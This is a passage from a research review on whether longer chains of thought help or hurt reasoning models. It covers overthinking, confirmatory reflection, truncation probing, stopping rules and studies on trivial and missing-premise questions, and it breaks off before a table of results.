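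However, responses of intermediate length can be more accurate than the shortest ones. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) rescales response lengths for each AIME 2024 problem from 0 (the shortest) to 1 (the longest). For DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, accuracy rose with length and then fell.

In *To Think or Not to Think*, this pattern appears mainly on questions the model solves some of the time. Accuracy on them was highest when a response was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. Length made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions, partly because accuracy can't vary much on a question the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

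These comparisons still can't establish that length causes errors. As with reflection in R1-Zero, the model may write more because an attempt is already going wrong. The same objection appears on the LessWrong forum's page about *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. If a model makes an algebra mistake after 1,000 tokens and spends the next 8,000 looking for it, stopping it at 2,000 would not have produced the right answer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, conclude that the content of the reasoning matters, not its length.

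Length can be a useful sign that a response is wrong, even if the length didn't cause the error. Someone who has sampled ten responses to the same question may therefore be right to trust the shorter ones.

### Models trained to write different amounts

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* comes closer to an experiment, because the researchers changed response length through training. They trained three small models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, in separate runs on the same mathematics problems. Some runs had no length control, and others used one of several methods for favouring short responses, with the strength varied. They also trained the first model on programming problems. They then sampled 64 responses to each problem in the two AIME exams and another contest set.

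In most settings, accuracy was highest at an intermediate response length. The exceptions were on AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, where the accuracy of two models rose with length over the whole range tested. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 27.4% to 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B-Base from 13.3% to 21.5%. The researchers think that even the models with the longest responses may not have reached the length at which accuracy on such problems starts to fall.

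They also tested two other explanations on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The peak remained when every run had the same computing time, which tested whether models that write less learn less because they process fewer tokens in training. The decline remained when the test limit was doubled to 64,000 tokens to check whether long responses fail only because they are cut off.

Accuracy here means the chance that a single response is correct. Mode accuracy is how often the most common answer to a problem is correct. It kept improving as responses got longer, even where accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall.

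A made-up test of two problems shows how both can happen:

| Reasoning | Problem A, correct responses | Problem B, correct responses | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 90% | 30% | 60% | On A only |
| Longer | 65% | 45% | 55% | On both |

With shorter reasoning, 40% of the responses to problem B give the same wrong answer, making it the most common answer. With longer reasoning, the wrong responses to B are spread over many answers, none with more than 20%, and the correct answer is the most common at 45%. But the responses to problem A also become more spread out, and average accuracy falls. A user who asks once therefore does better with shorter reasoning, while one who samples many responses and takes the most common answer does better with longer reasoning.

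So the best length depends on how people will use the model. It also depends on the problems, as the AIME 2025 results show.

In an early version of the paper, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained without a length penalty wrote longer responses than was best for its accuracy. This is hard to explain if responses lengthen only because length helps, since a reward for correct answers should stop favouring extra text once accuracy peaks. A length bias or a habit that spreads would explain it better. The inference is not certain, because accuracy may peak at a different length on the training problems, where the researchers sampled responses more randomly than in the tests.

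The early version also compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not learned to write long chains of thought. The base model's accuracy rose steadily with response length and fell consistently as length penalties got stronger. The researchers concluded that length penalties may hinder a model from learning to reason, and suggested that it needs long exploratory responses to do so.

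That claim no longer appears in the abstract of the version listed at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. The later experiments use Qwen3-1.7B-Base only for preliminary work and replace it with Qwen3-4B-Base as the base model. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base gained from length throughout, but elsewhere it followed the general pattern. The idea remains plausible, but the direct evidence for it comes from one small model.

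### Accumulating errors

If every additional step is another chance to make a mistake, there should be a best number of steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turn this idea into a formula. (They are not the team behind *Anti-Length Shift*.) A problem contains $T$ operations, such as additions, and the model splits them evenly over $N$ steps. At each step the model has to pick out the right piece of the problem, which fails with probability $\sigma$, and then solve that piece. The second part fails with probability $T/(NM)$, where $M$ stands for the model's ability, so smaller pieces and abler models mean fewer mistakes. The answer is correct only if every step is, which gives

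$$A(N)=\alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^{N}$$

with $\alpha$ a constant. With few steps, each piece is too hard. With many, the small risk $\sigma$ adds up. Setting $\sigma$ to 1% and $\alpha$ to 1 gives the following accuracies:

| Ability | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M=T$ | 25% | 30% | 32% | 24% |
| $M=2T$ | 55% | 56% | 55% | 40% |

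Doubling the model's ability $M$ reduces the best number of steps from about eight to about four. In general, the best number is inversely proportional to $M$ and grows with $T$. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses a separate theory and also predicts that the best number is lower for more capable models.

The team tested the prediction on the Qwen2.5 instruction-following models, using 30 difficult MATH questions per model and 60 solutions of varying length per question. The best length was about 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Across 100 questions, the smallest model's best length also tended to be greater on questions it answered less accurately, with a correlation of 0.57.

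For the largest model, accuracy at the best length was as much as 40 points higher than at the longest length. This probably overstates the gap, because the researchers chose the best length by its measured accuracy, and the highest of several noisy averages tends to be partly luck.

*When More is Less* also argues that reinforcement learning should settle on the most accurate length if a model chooses among several lengths and is rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on addition problems with solutions of 5, 6, 8, 12 and 24 steps in equal proportions, then applied PPO. The model moved towards five-step solutions, which were right 96% of the time, compared with 68% for 24-step solutions. A Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained with GRPO on programming problems also wrote shorter chains of thought as its accuracy improved.

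R1-Zero, by contrast, became more accurate as its responses grew. This fits the theory if R1-Zero started well below its best length, or if the problems it was learning to solve needed more steps. But the formula also assumes that one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The researchers treat checking and backtracking as further ways of dividing up a task and do not model them separately. A reasoning model can sometimes recover from a bad start, in which case additional tokens remove errors as well as add them. I expect the formula to fit chains of plain arithmetic much better than the long, self-correcting responses that reinforcement learning produces.

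Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that errors also become more likely as a chain gets longer, because the model has to keep track of more of its own text. On puzzles about rearranging items, GPT-4o's accuracy was 78% when the solution needed 10 moves, 34% when it needed 30, and below 10% when it needed more than 50. They attribute these failures to extended reasoning, but puzzles that need more moves are also harder, so the decline doesn't show that a longer response to the same puzzle is less accurate. When prompts encouraged longer reasoning, accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, so the extra length seems to have made little difference.

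### Forcing a model to continue

Researchers can also lengthen a response without further training. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) blocked the marker that ends a model's chain of thought and inserted the word "Wait", so the model continued reasoning. They did this several times per response, using three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that had been trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

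As responses got longer, accuracy rose at first and then fell. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the smallest model went from 82.2% with 385 tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then down to 70.3% with 15,980. The researchers changed the length themselves, so a model's tendency to write more when it is failing to solve a problem can't explain the decline.

Their explanation is that continued reasoning makes the model's answers vary more. They sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers disagree more. On GSM8K, the entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average chain of thought grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

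A simple model shows why spreading could first help and then hurt. Let the answers follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and let the reward be another bell curve, with variance $\sigma_r^2$, whose centre lies a distance $d$ away. The expected reward is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s}\right),\qquad s=\sigma_\pi^2+\sigma_r^2$$

This rises until $s$ equals $d^2$ and falls afterwards. Some scatter brings a few answers closer to the right one if the model's usual answer is far from it, but scatter only makes answers less accurate if the usual answer is already right.

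Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion caused by randomness, which seems too strong. Their simple model assumes that the centre of the answer distribution stays fixed as reasoning gets longer, but *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports models whose most common answer became more accurate with length. Ghosal and colleagues' finding of a later decline is more convincing, but it concerns an unusual situation, in which a model has finished a grade-school problem and has to go on for thousands of tokens. The model is then probably writing text quite unlike anything it wrote in training.

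The experiment is more informative about how best to use a fixed number of tokens. At about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, forcing the smallest model to continue reasoning lowered its accuracy by 11.8 points. Using the same number of tokens to generate separate responses and taking the most common answer raised it by 10.1 points.

### Tasks designed to make long reasoning fail

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In their controlled setup, they requested different amounts of reasoning through a token budget in the prompt or a model's built-in settings. In their natural setup, they sampled five responses to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. Only the controlled setup changes length deliberately, and the two setups often give different results.

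The simplest task was a counting question with irrelevant material added. A prompt might state that someone has an apple and an orange, give some statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% with its longest reasoning, in both setups. When the prompt contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning lengthened in the natural setup, but not in the controlled setup. R1 may therefore have written its longest responses when it had already gone wrong. When the distractions were code snippets, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning.

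Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

On logic puzzles that require tracking many clues, Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 were less accurate when their natural responses were longer. In the longest responses, the models tended to test every possibility and second-guess earlier deductions. In the controlled setup, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as reasoning lengthened, and o3's changes were mostly within the margin of error. Gema and colleagues suggest that models overthink more when they choose the length themselves. It is at least as likely that running into a contradiction makes a model write more.

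The controlled results for Claude Opus 4 are good evidence that extra reasoning can cause mistakes. They don't show that it usually does, because the researchers designed the tasks to expose such failures. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, the models stayed highly accurate as they reasoned longer.

### Higher effort settings in current models

Several developers now let users choose how much effort a model spends, and comparing scores across settings is a more ordinary way to test whether longer reasoning helps. For Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model from Anthropic, the testing company Artificial Analysis lists scores of 43 at medium effort, 47 at high, 50 at extra high and 49 at the maximum. More effort evidently helped up to the extra high setting. The last increase brought no visible improvement, though the one-point drop is too small to be evidence of harm.

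These figures have an advantage over forced continuation because the model is working as its developer intended. But they don't isolate the effect of the chain of thought, since a higher setting may also change other parts of the model's work, and they don't give the number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's charts for Claude Opus 5, described in claudefa.st's *Claude Opus 5*, plot scores from low to maximum effort against dollars per task, so they don't directly show how much reasoning each score took.

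*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports token counts for some 2025 models. GPT-5 correctly answered 20.1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA with no reasoning tokens, and 41.4% with an average of 477. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, its accuracy rose from 14.6% with no reasoning tokens to 64.9% with an average of 675. The SimpleQA gain is much larger than the few points that ordinary chat models gained on multiple-choice recall tests in Kurtulush's experiments, so a little reasoning can evidently help with recall too.

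Reasoning did not always make answers more trustworthy. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 12.6% to 22.4%, but the paper's measure of hallucination, or invented answers, also rose, from 29.1% to 48.1%. These comparisons are all between some reasoning and none, but the paper also found that adding still more reasoning was not yet an effective way to improve on such questions.

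The amount of reasoning a task needs also varies by model. AI Productivity, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, than earlier Claude models did at maximum effort. This fits the prediction that more capable models need fewer steps, although the newer model may differ from the earlier ones in many other ways.

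## What models gain by checking an answer they already have

Reasoning models often reach an answer partway through the chain of thought, then check it or solve the problem again. Comparing whole responses by length can't show whether that later text helps, so several teams have studied what models write after their first answer.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 plus 3

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "overthinking" in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, what 2 plus 3 is. It wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, and the first reached the correct answer after 39 tokens. Later solutions counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction and redid it in binary and Roman numerals.

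The team proposed two measures of this waste. Outcome efficiency is the share of a response's tokens that the model needs to reach its first correct answer, here 39/901, or 4.3%. A response that never contains the correct answer scores zero, so a model that writes one solution per problem has an outcome efficiency equal to its accuracy.

Process efficiency is the share of a response's tokens in solutions that try a new strategy, correct or not. Another language model sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies. The first solution to use each strategy counts as new, and these seven solutions contain 323 tokens, so process efficiency is 35.8%.

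The averages on real test sets were less extreme. ASDIV is a set of elementary-school word problems, and MATH500 contains competition problems:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Solutions per response | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| MATH500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
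| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

Both models wrote more solutions for easier problems. On MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest. Harder problems still took more tokens, because each solution was longer. (Other researchers have since built whole benchmarks of trivial questions.)

In more than 92% of the responses that contained the correct answer, the first solution was already correct. In the rest, up to 8%, a later solution was the first to get it right. For a model that solves about 93% of the problems, several percentage points of accuracy could therefore depend on those later solutions.

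### Reflection that repeats the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured this gain directly, using 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. A separate language model marked every line that contained a possible final answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection.

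More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning they repeated the same answer, right or wrong. Usually, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. That percentage understates the value of checking, since many reflections start from an answer that is already correct. Across the eight models, the text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

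*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* reports that when DeepSeek-R1 kept checking after reaching an answer, it corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that later solutions do more harm than good. On AIME 2025, excluding cases where every solution was correct, later solutions were wrong after a correct first one in 13% to 19% of cases and correct after a wrong first one in only 4% to 7%. These figures seem to be averages over the later solutions, and a model can write a wrong later solution without adopting its answer. Kang and colleagues' comparison of first and final answers is therefore the better guide to how checking affects accuracy.

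Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps explain why late checks fix so little. They inserted text telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early in its reasoning. While the model was on its first solution, it properly corrected the error 67% of the time. In later solutions it did so less than 5% of the time, and usually changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic.

Reflections in training data can still be useful. Kang and colleagues took correct responses that stated the answer more than six times and made six training sets of 28 million tokens each, cutting the responses off after the first statement of the answer in one set, the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two ordinary models on these sets. Models trained on responses cut at the sixth answer were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on responses cut at the first. Of that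 gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later reflections, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response.

The researchers suggest that these responses show several ways to reach the same answer, which helps the model on its first attempt. But when they varied the share of training responses that corrected a wrong answer from 0% to 100%, the models became no better at correcting their own wrong answers.

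Reinforcement learning also improved mainly the first answer. In a comparison of two models before and after this training, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Later reflections added 0.1 and 0.3 points. On this evidence, a learned ability to correct finished answers explains very little of the gain in accuracy. But these figures do not measure the value of checking during the working, because a mistake corrected before the model states any answer counts toward first-answer accuracy.

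### Cutting a chain of thought at every step

Kang and colleagues could count only answers that the model wrote down. To find out what a model would answer at other points, researchers cut its chain of thought after each step, add text that makes it answer immediately, and compare the result with the correct answer. If every cut from step 12 onward gives the same answer, the model had settled on it by step 12, even if it went on for another 40 steps.

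With this method, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the point where the model would first have given its final answer. This figure covers both correct and wrong final answers, so it measures how much of the reasoning was redundant, not whether the extra reasoning did harm.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, separate the two. They find the first cut that gives the correct answer and call everything after it overthinking. It is verbose if the final answer is still correct and harmful if the final answer is wrong. Most of their tests involved images, but they also tested two models on text-only questions from AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

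| Model | Test | Accuracy at full length | Accuracy if stopped at first correct cut | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

These rates probably include many lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so a model guessing independently at ten cuts would pick the correct one at least once 94% of the time. Real guesses at neighbouring cuts are not independent, but Qwen3's GPQA responses averaged more than 125 steps. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions, where guessing is harder. This counts against pure chance, but a model can also give the correct answer to a free-form question at some cut while it is still undecided between a few candidates.

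*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by sampling 16 answers at every cut, a method called step-wise truncation probing. The study covers six models and 963 questions in four benchmark groups, with 16 chains of thought per question and cuts roughly every 256 tokens.

If $P(k)$ is the share of correct answers after step $k$ and $L(k)$ is the number of tokens up to that point, the method finds the earliest step $k^*$ at which $P$ reaches its highest value. For a chain of $n$ steps, the two measures are

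$$\text{overthinking ratio}=1-\frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)},\qquad \text{accuracy degradation}=P(k^*)-P(n)$$

On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the peak, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points below it. The benchmark groups differed considerably:

| Benchmark group | Tokens after the peak | Drop from peak to end |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
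| GPQA-Diamond | 61.4% | 16.98 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.42 points |

MATH500 had the most redundant text but the smallest loss, so a lot of verbose overthinking does not necessarily mean a lot of harmful overthinking.

The drops are too large, like the gap in *When More is Less*, because the peak is the highest of many noisy estimates. Suppose a model would answer correctly half the time at each of 30 cuts, so that further reasoning changes nothing. With 16 answers per cut, the highest-scoring cut would typically show about 12 correct answers, and accuracy would seem to fall 25 points by the end of the chain. Guan and colleagues found an average drop of 11.07 points with four answers per cut and 9.03 with 16. The drop would presumably shrink further with more answers. This noise matters least when a model is almost always right, which may partly explain the small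 drop on MATH500.

### Why hindsight overstates the gain from stopping

Stopping a response at the first point where it would give the correct answer requires knowing that answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 responses would be correct if stopped after 1,000 tokens. The model instead continues, gets 5 of those wrong and corrects 30 of the other 40, so it finishes with 85 correct. Someone who knew which 5 to stop would get 90 correct, but stopping every response at 1,000 tokens would get only 60.

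Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, make the comparison exact. At any point $t$, let $\pi_t$ be the probability that the answer the model would give now is correct, and $\Phi_t$ the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues. The expected gain in accuracy from stopping is

$$\pi_t-\Phi_t$$

A forecast of the final result is therefore not enough to decide when to stop. If two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being correct, stopping helps the first chain and hurts the second. Watching the forecast over time doesn't help either, because an accurate forecast already accounts for any damage further reasoning will do, so it doesn't drift down predictably.

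The researchers took 379 points in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's reasoning on MATH-500 problems where the model already had the correct answer. They chose these points without looking at how the original chain ended, and let the model continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

Twelve of the 379 original chains ended with a wrong answer. When the model continued again from the same points in those twelve, it kept the correct answer 48% of the time. Their failures were therefore partly due to chance and are not clear evidence that the model should have stopped, although the losses were concentrated in a small number of problems.

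With perfect hindsight, stopping each chain at its best checkpoint raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. It also saved 39% of the tokens. None of the usable stopping rules that Zhou and colleagues tested improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

*ThinkBrake* reports a much larger benefit, with perfect stopping rescuing 61% of failures on AIME. It allowed a stop after every sentence, while Zhou and colleagues checked only every 512 tokens. More frequent checks are more likely to catch a correct answer that the model later abandons. The models and problems also differ, so the spacing of checks may not explain the whole gap.

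Zhou and colleagues also explain why accuracy can appear to fall as reasoning continues, even when the reasoning helps. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points, even though the chains that continued throughout improved by 8.5 points. The average fell because chains on easier problems finished early, mostly with correct answers, leaving the harder problems.

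Simple stopping rules can even make harmful overthinking more common. In the image-based tests by Caldarella and colleagues, stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps roughly halved the length of the reasoning. But accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Apparently, some models had reached the correct answer, switched to a wrong one long enough to trigger the rule, and would have returned to the correct answer if they had continued.

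### Whether models signal that they are done

A usable rule needs some sign that the current answer is good. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models already produce one, but that ordinary sampling misses it. (They are not the team behind *Balanced Aggregation*.)

Their search tracks several partial chains of thought at once and extends each with its most likely next tokens, instead of drawing one token at a time. It keeps the chains with the highest average log-probability over all their tokens so far. When the marker that ends the reasoning appeared among the candidates in a wide search, it consistently ranked first by this score. The marker's next-token probability could still be fairly low, so ordinary sampling would often have continued the reasoning.

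On 100 MATH-500 problems, the search raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut the average response from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens. When the search ranked chains by the latest token's probability alone and accepted the end marker whenever it appeared, the average response shrank to 2,129 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%.

A faster version called SAGE extends each chain by a whole reasoning step at a time. After GRPO training in which SAGE generated two of the eight rollouts per question, Qwen3-8B scored 95.0% on MATH-500 with 3,015 tokens, compared with 93.6% and 4,470 tokens after ordinary GRPO. On AIME 2025, both models scored 66.6%, but the one trained with SAGE used 28% fewer tokens.

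These results show that models can produce shorter correct chains and assign them high probability, which is a weaker claim than that models know when to stop. The search finds its signal by comparing several chains, which a model writing a single response cannot do. Some of the accuracy gain may also come from avoiding unlikely tokens, because the ordinary sampling in that test had no added step to favour likely ones.

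*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear formula applied to a model's internal activity at the end of each reasoning step predicted how much reasoning remained. But if a model habitually checks an answer three times, its internal activity could accurately predict the remaining length without indicating that the third check is unnecessary.

### When checking repairs errors

Whether checking pays depends on how often the first answer is right. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answer, $f$ the chance that checking fixes a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a correct one. Checking then changes accuracy by

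$$(1-a)f-as$$

Suppose checking spoils 2% of correct answers. If the first answer is right 90% of the time, checking has to fix more than 18% of wrong answers to raise accuracy, but if the first answer is right half the time, fixing just over 2% is enough. Checking should therefore help more on hard problems, yet in the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues, models checked more on easy ones.

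Experiments in which a model reviews its answer fit this pattern. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, *Beyond Surface Alignment* found that review helped on hard questions unless all the model's candidate answers were correct. On easy questions, it helped only when most, but not all, of the candidates were wrong.

*MatSciBench* tested five models without a reasoning phase on materials science. Reviewing their answers made 342 worse and improved 233. Most of the answers that got worse did so because the model treated something correct as a mistake. The improvements came mainly from fixing wrong formulas, calculation errors and conceptual errors. Models trained to reason may well review their work better than these did.

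Continued reasoning can also protect a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points where their small model had the correct answer and inserted a sentence claiming that it had made a mistake and suggesting a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when they forced it to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when they let it continue, almost the same as without the false hint.

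Several teams have measured what happens when models check less:

| Change | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer (Kang and colleagues) | 97.4% → 94.4% | 70.8% → 65.0% (2025) |
| Train QwQ to stop after its first correct solution (Chen and colleagues) | 93.0% → 91.0% | Not reported |
| Train QwQ to keep one further check (Chen and colleagues) | 93.0% → 92.8% | 46.7% → 43.3% (2024) |
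| Suppress words such as "wait" in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (Tu and colleagues) | 92.0% → 89.6% | 36.7% → 26.7% (2025) |

Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer halved its tokens on MATH500 but more than doubled its error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The small model that detected the first answer may have caused some of those errors. For QwQ, one further check recovered most of the accuracy lost on MATH500 and still left responses 45% shorter than the originals. These results suggest caution with rewards that penalize all text after the first correct answer.

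The AIME results are noisier, and QwQ's loss there equals one problem. Suppressing reflection words also removes checks the model would make before it has any answer, which may explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score fell so much. Tu and colleagues avoided that loss by suppressing the words less when their formula predicted that the model had a lot of reasoning left. The model then kept its score of 36.7% on AIME 2025 with 19% fewer tokens.

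## Long reasoning on trivial and unanswerable questions

Reasoning helps very little with some questions. Converting one metre to centimetres takes one remembered fact, and a question that omits a vital fact can't be answered. If models still reason at length about such questions, a learned ability to solve problems can't be the direct cause.

### Easy questions in OptimalThinkingBench

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on both easy and hard questions, because a model can avoid overthinking by never reasoning. For the easy set, Llama-4-Maverick wrote questions and answers in 72 subjects. The researchers kept a question only if the model gave its original answer all eight times it was asked again. This left 1,327 questions, and they added 133 from the two easiest levels of MATH.

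For the hard half, they started with 100 kinds of reasoning puzzle and four mathematics benchmarks. They kept those on which Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning beat the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B without reasoning by more than 10 percentage points. The result was 550 puzzles and 60 contest problems.

On the easy half, a correct answer reached with $k$ thinking tokens scores $1-k/1000$, or zero if $k$ exceeds 1,000. A correct answer after 200 tokens therefore scores 0.8. The hard half counts only accuracy. If $E$ and $H$ are the scores on the two halves, the combined score is

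$$F_1=\frac{2EH}{E+H}$$

which stays close to the lower of the two. Some of the results were as follows:

| Model | Reasoning | Thinking tokens, easy | Accuracy, easy | Score, easy | Accuracy, hard | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | On | 235 | 97.5% | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | On | 154 | 97.1% | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 706 | 99.3% | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
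| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 0 | 97.4% | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | On | 1,632 | 98.3% | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Off | 0 | 96.9% | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |

Reasoning added less than two points on the easy half and at least 26 on the hard half. This contrast partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. A model without a reasoning phase always got the easy ones right, and reasoning had already helped Qwen3 on the hard ones. The token counts are more informative. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better than Qwen3-235B-A22B on the hard half and used less than a tenth as many thinking tokens on the easy half, so long reasoning about easy questions is evidently not necessary for doing well on hard ones.

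Superficial features of a question also affected length. Models reasoned much longer on questions with numerical answers than on other kinds, even when the answer was a simple fact, and usually without any gain in accuracy. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that heavy training on mathematics leads models to treat numbers as a sign that they need to calculate. This fits the view that models pick up habits on hard problems and carry them over to questions that resemble those problems.

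When told not to overthink, Qwen3 models used 23% fewer thinking tokens on the easy half with no loss of accuracy, but their accuracy on the hard half fell by 1.1 points.

### The date 1,000 days from now

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, compared 14 models on simple arithmetic, date calculations, logic puzzles and factual questions. They report that reasoning took five to twenty times as long on simple questions, with little or no improvement. They also varied the difficulty. The results for Qwen3-235B-A22B, with length in words, included these:

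| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Words without | Words with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV, first grade | 97.4% | 100.0% | 47 | 320 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

The paper's title uses the example of finding the date 1,000 days from now, which is harder than it looks. The more difficult date questions involve counting hundreds or thousands of days and allowing for leap years, and the model got most of them wrong without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is wasted on both trivial questions and questions beyond a model's capacity. Their figures support the claim about trivial questions better than the claim about questions beyond its capacity, because the largest gain in the table,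 37 points, came on the hardest questions.

To study the content of the reasoning, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide each chain of thought into pieces that each reached an answer, and label each piece as, for example, a check, a correction or a return to an earlier path. They then drew each chain as a graph of its distinct answers and merged the graphs for similar questions.

In chains with at least three distinct answers, Qwen3-235B-A22B tended to explore, so the correct answer could appear at almost any point and the model might then abandon it. Qwen3-32B and two other models usually approached the correct answer gradually in these chains, then checked it repeatedly.

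The difference affects when a model should stop reasoning. On the level-3 date questions, Zhang and colleagues stopped each model once it had checked the same answer twice in a row. This roughly halved response length for both models, but Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy rose from 52.9% to 62.2% while Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.8% to 68.9%. Waiting for a third check raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 80.2%.

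### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made questions unanswerable by removing a fact needed to solve them. They define a question as having a missing premise if the full set of facts leads to exactly one answer but the facts left after the removal do not.

They built four sets:

- 50 formulas containing undefined variables, such as a request for the value of ln(*a* + *b*)
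- 300 elementary word problems, each paired with the question from a different problem
- 582 GSM8K problems with one numerical condition removed
- 58 competition problems from MATH with one necessary condition removed

People checked the altered word problems and discarded any that were still solvable. The models got no hint that anything might be missing. On the GSM8K set, the results for two ordinary models and four reasoning models were as follows:

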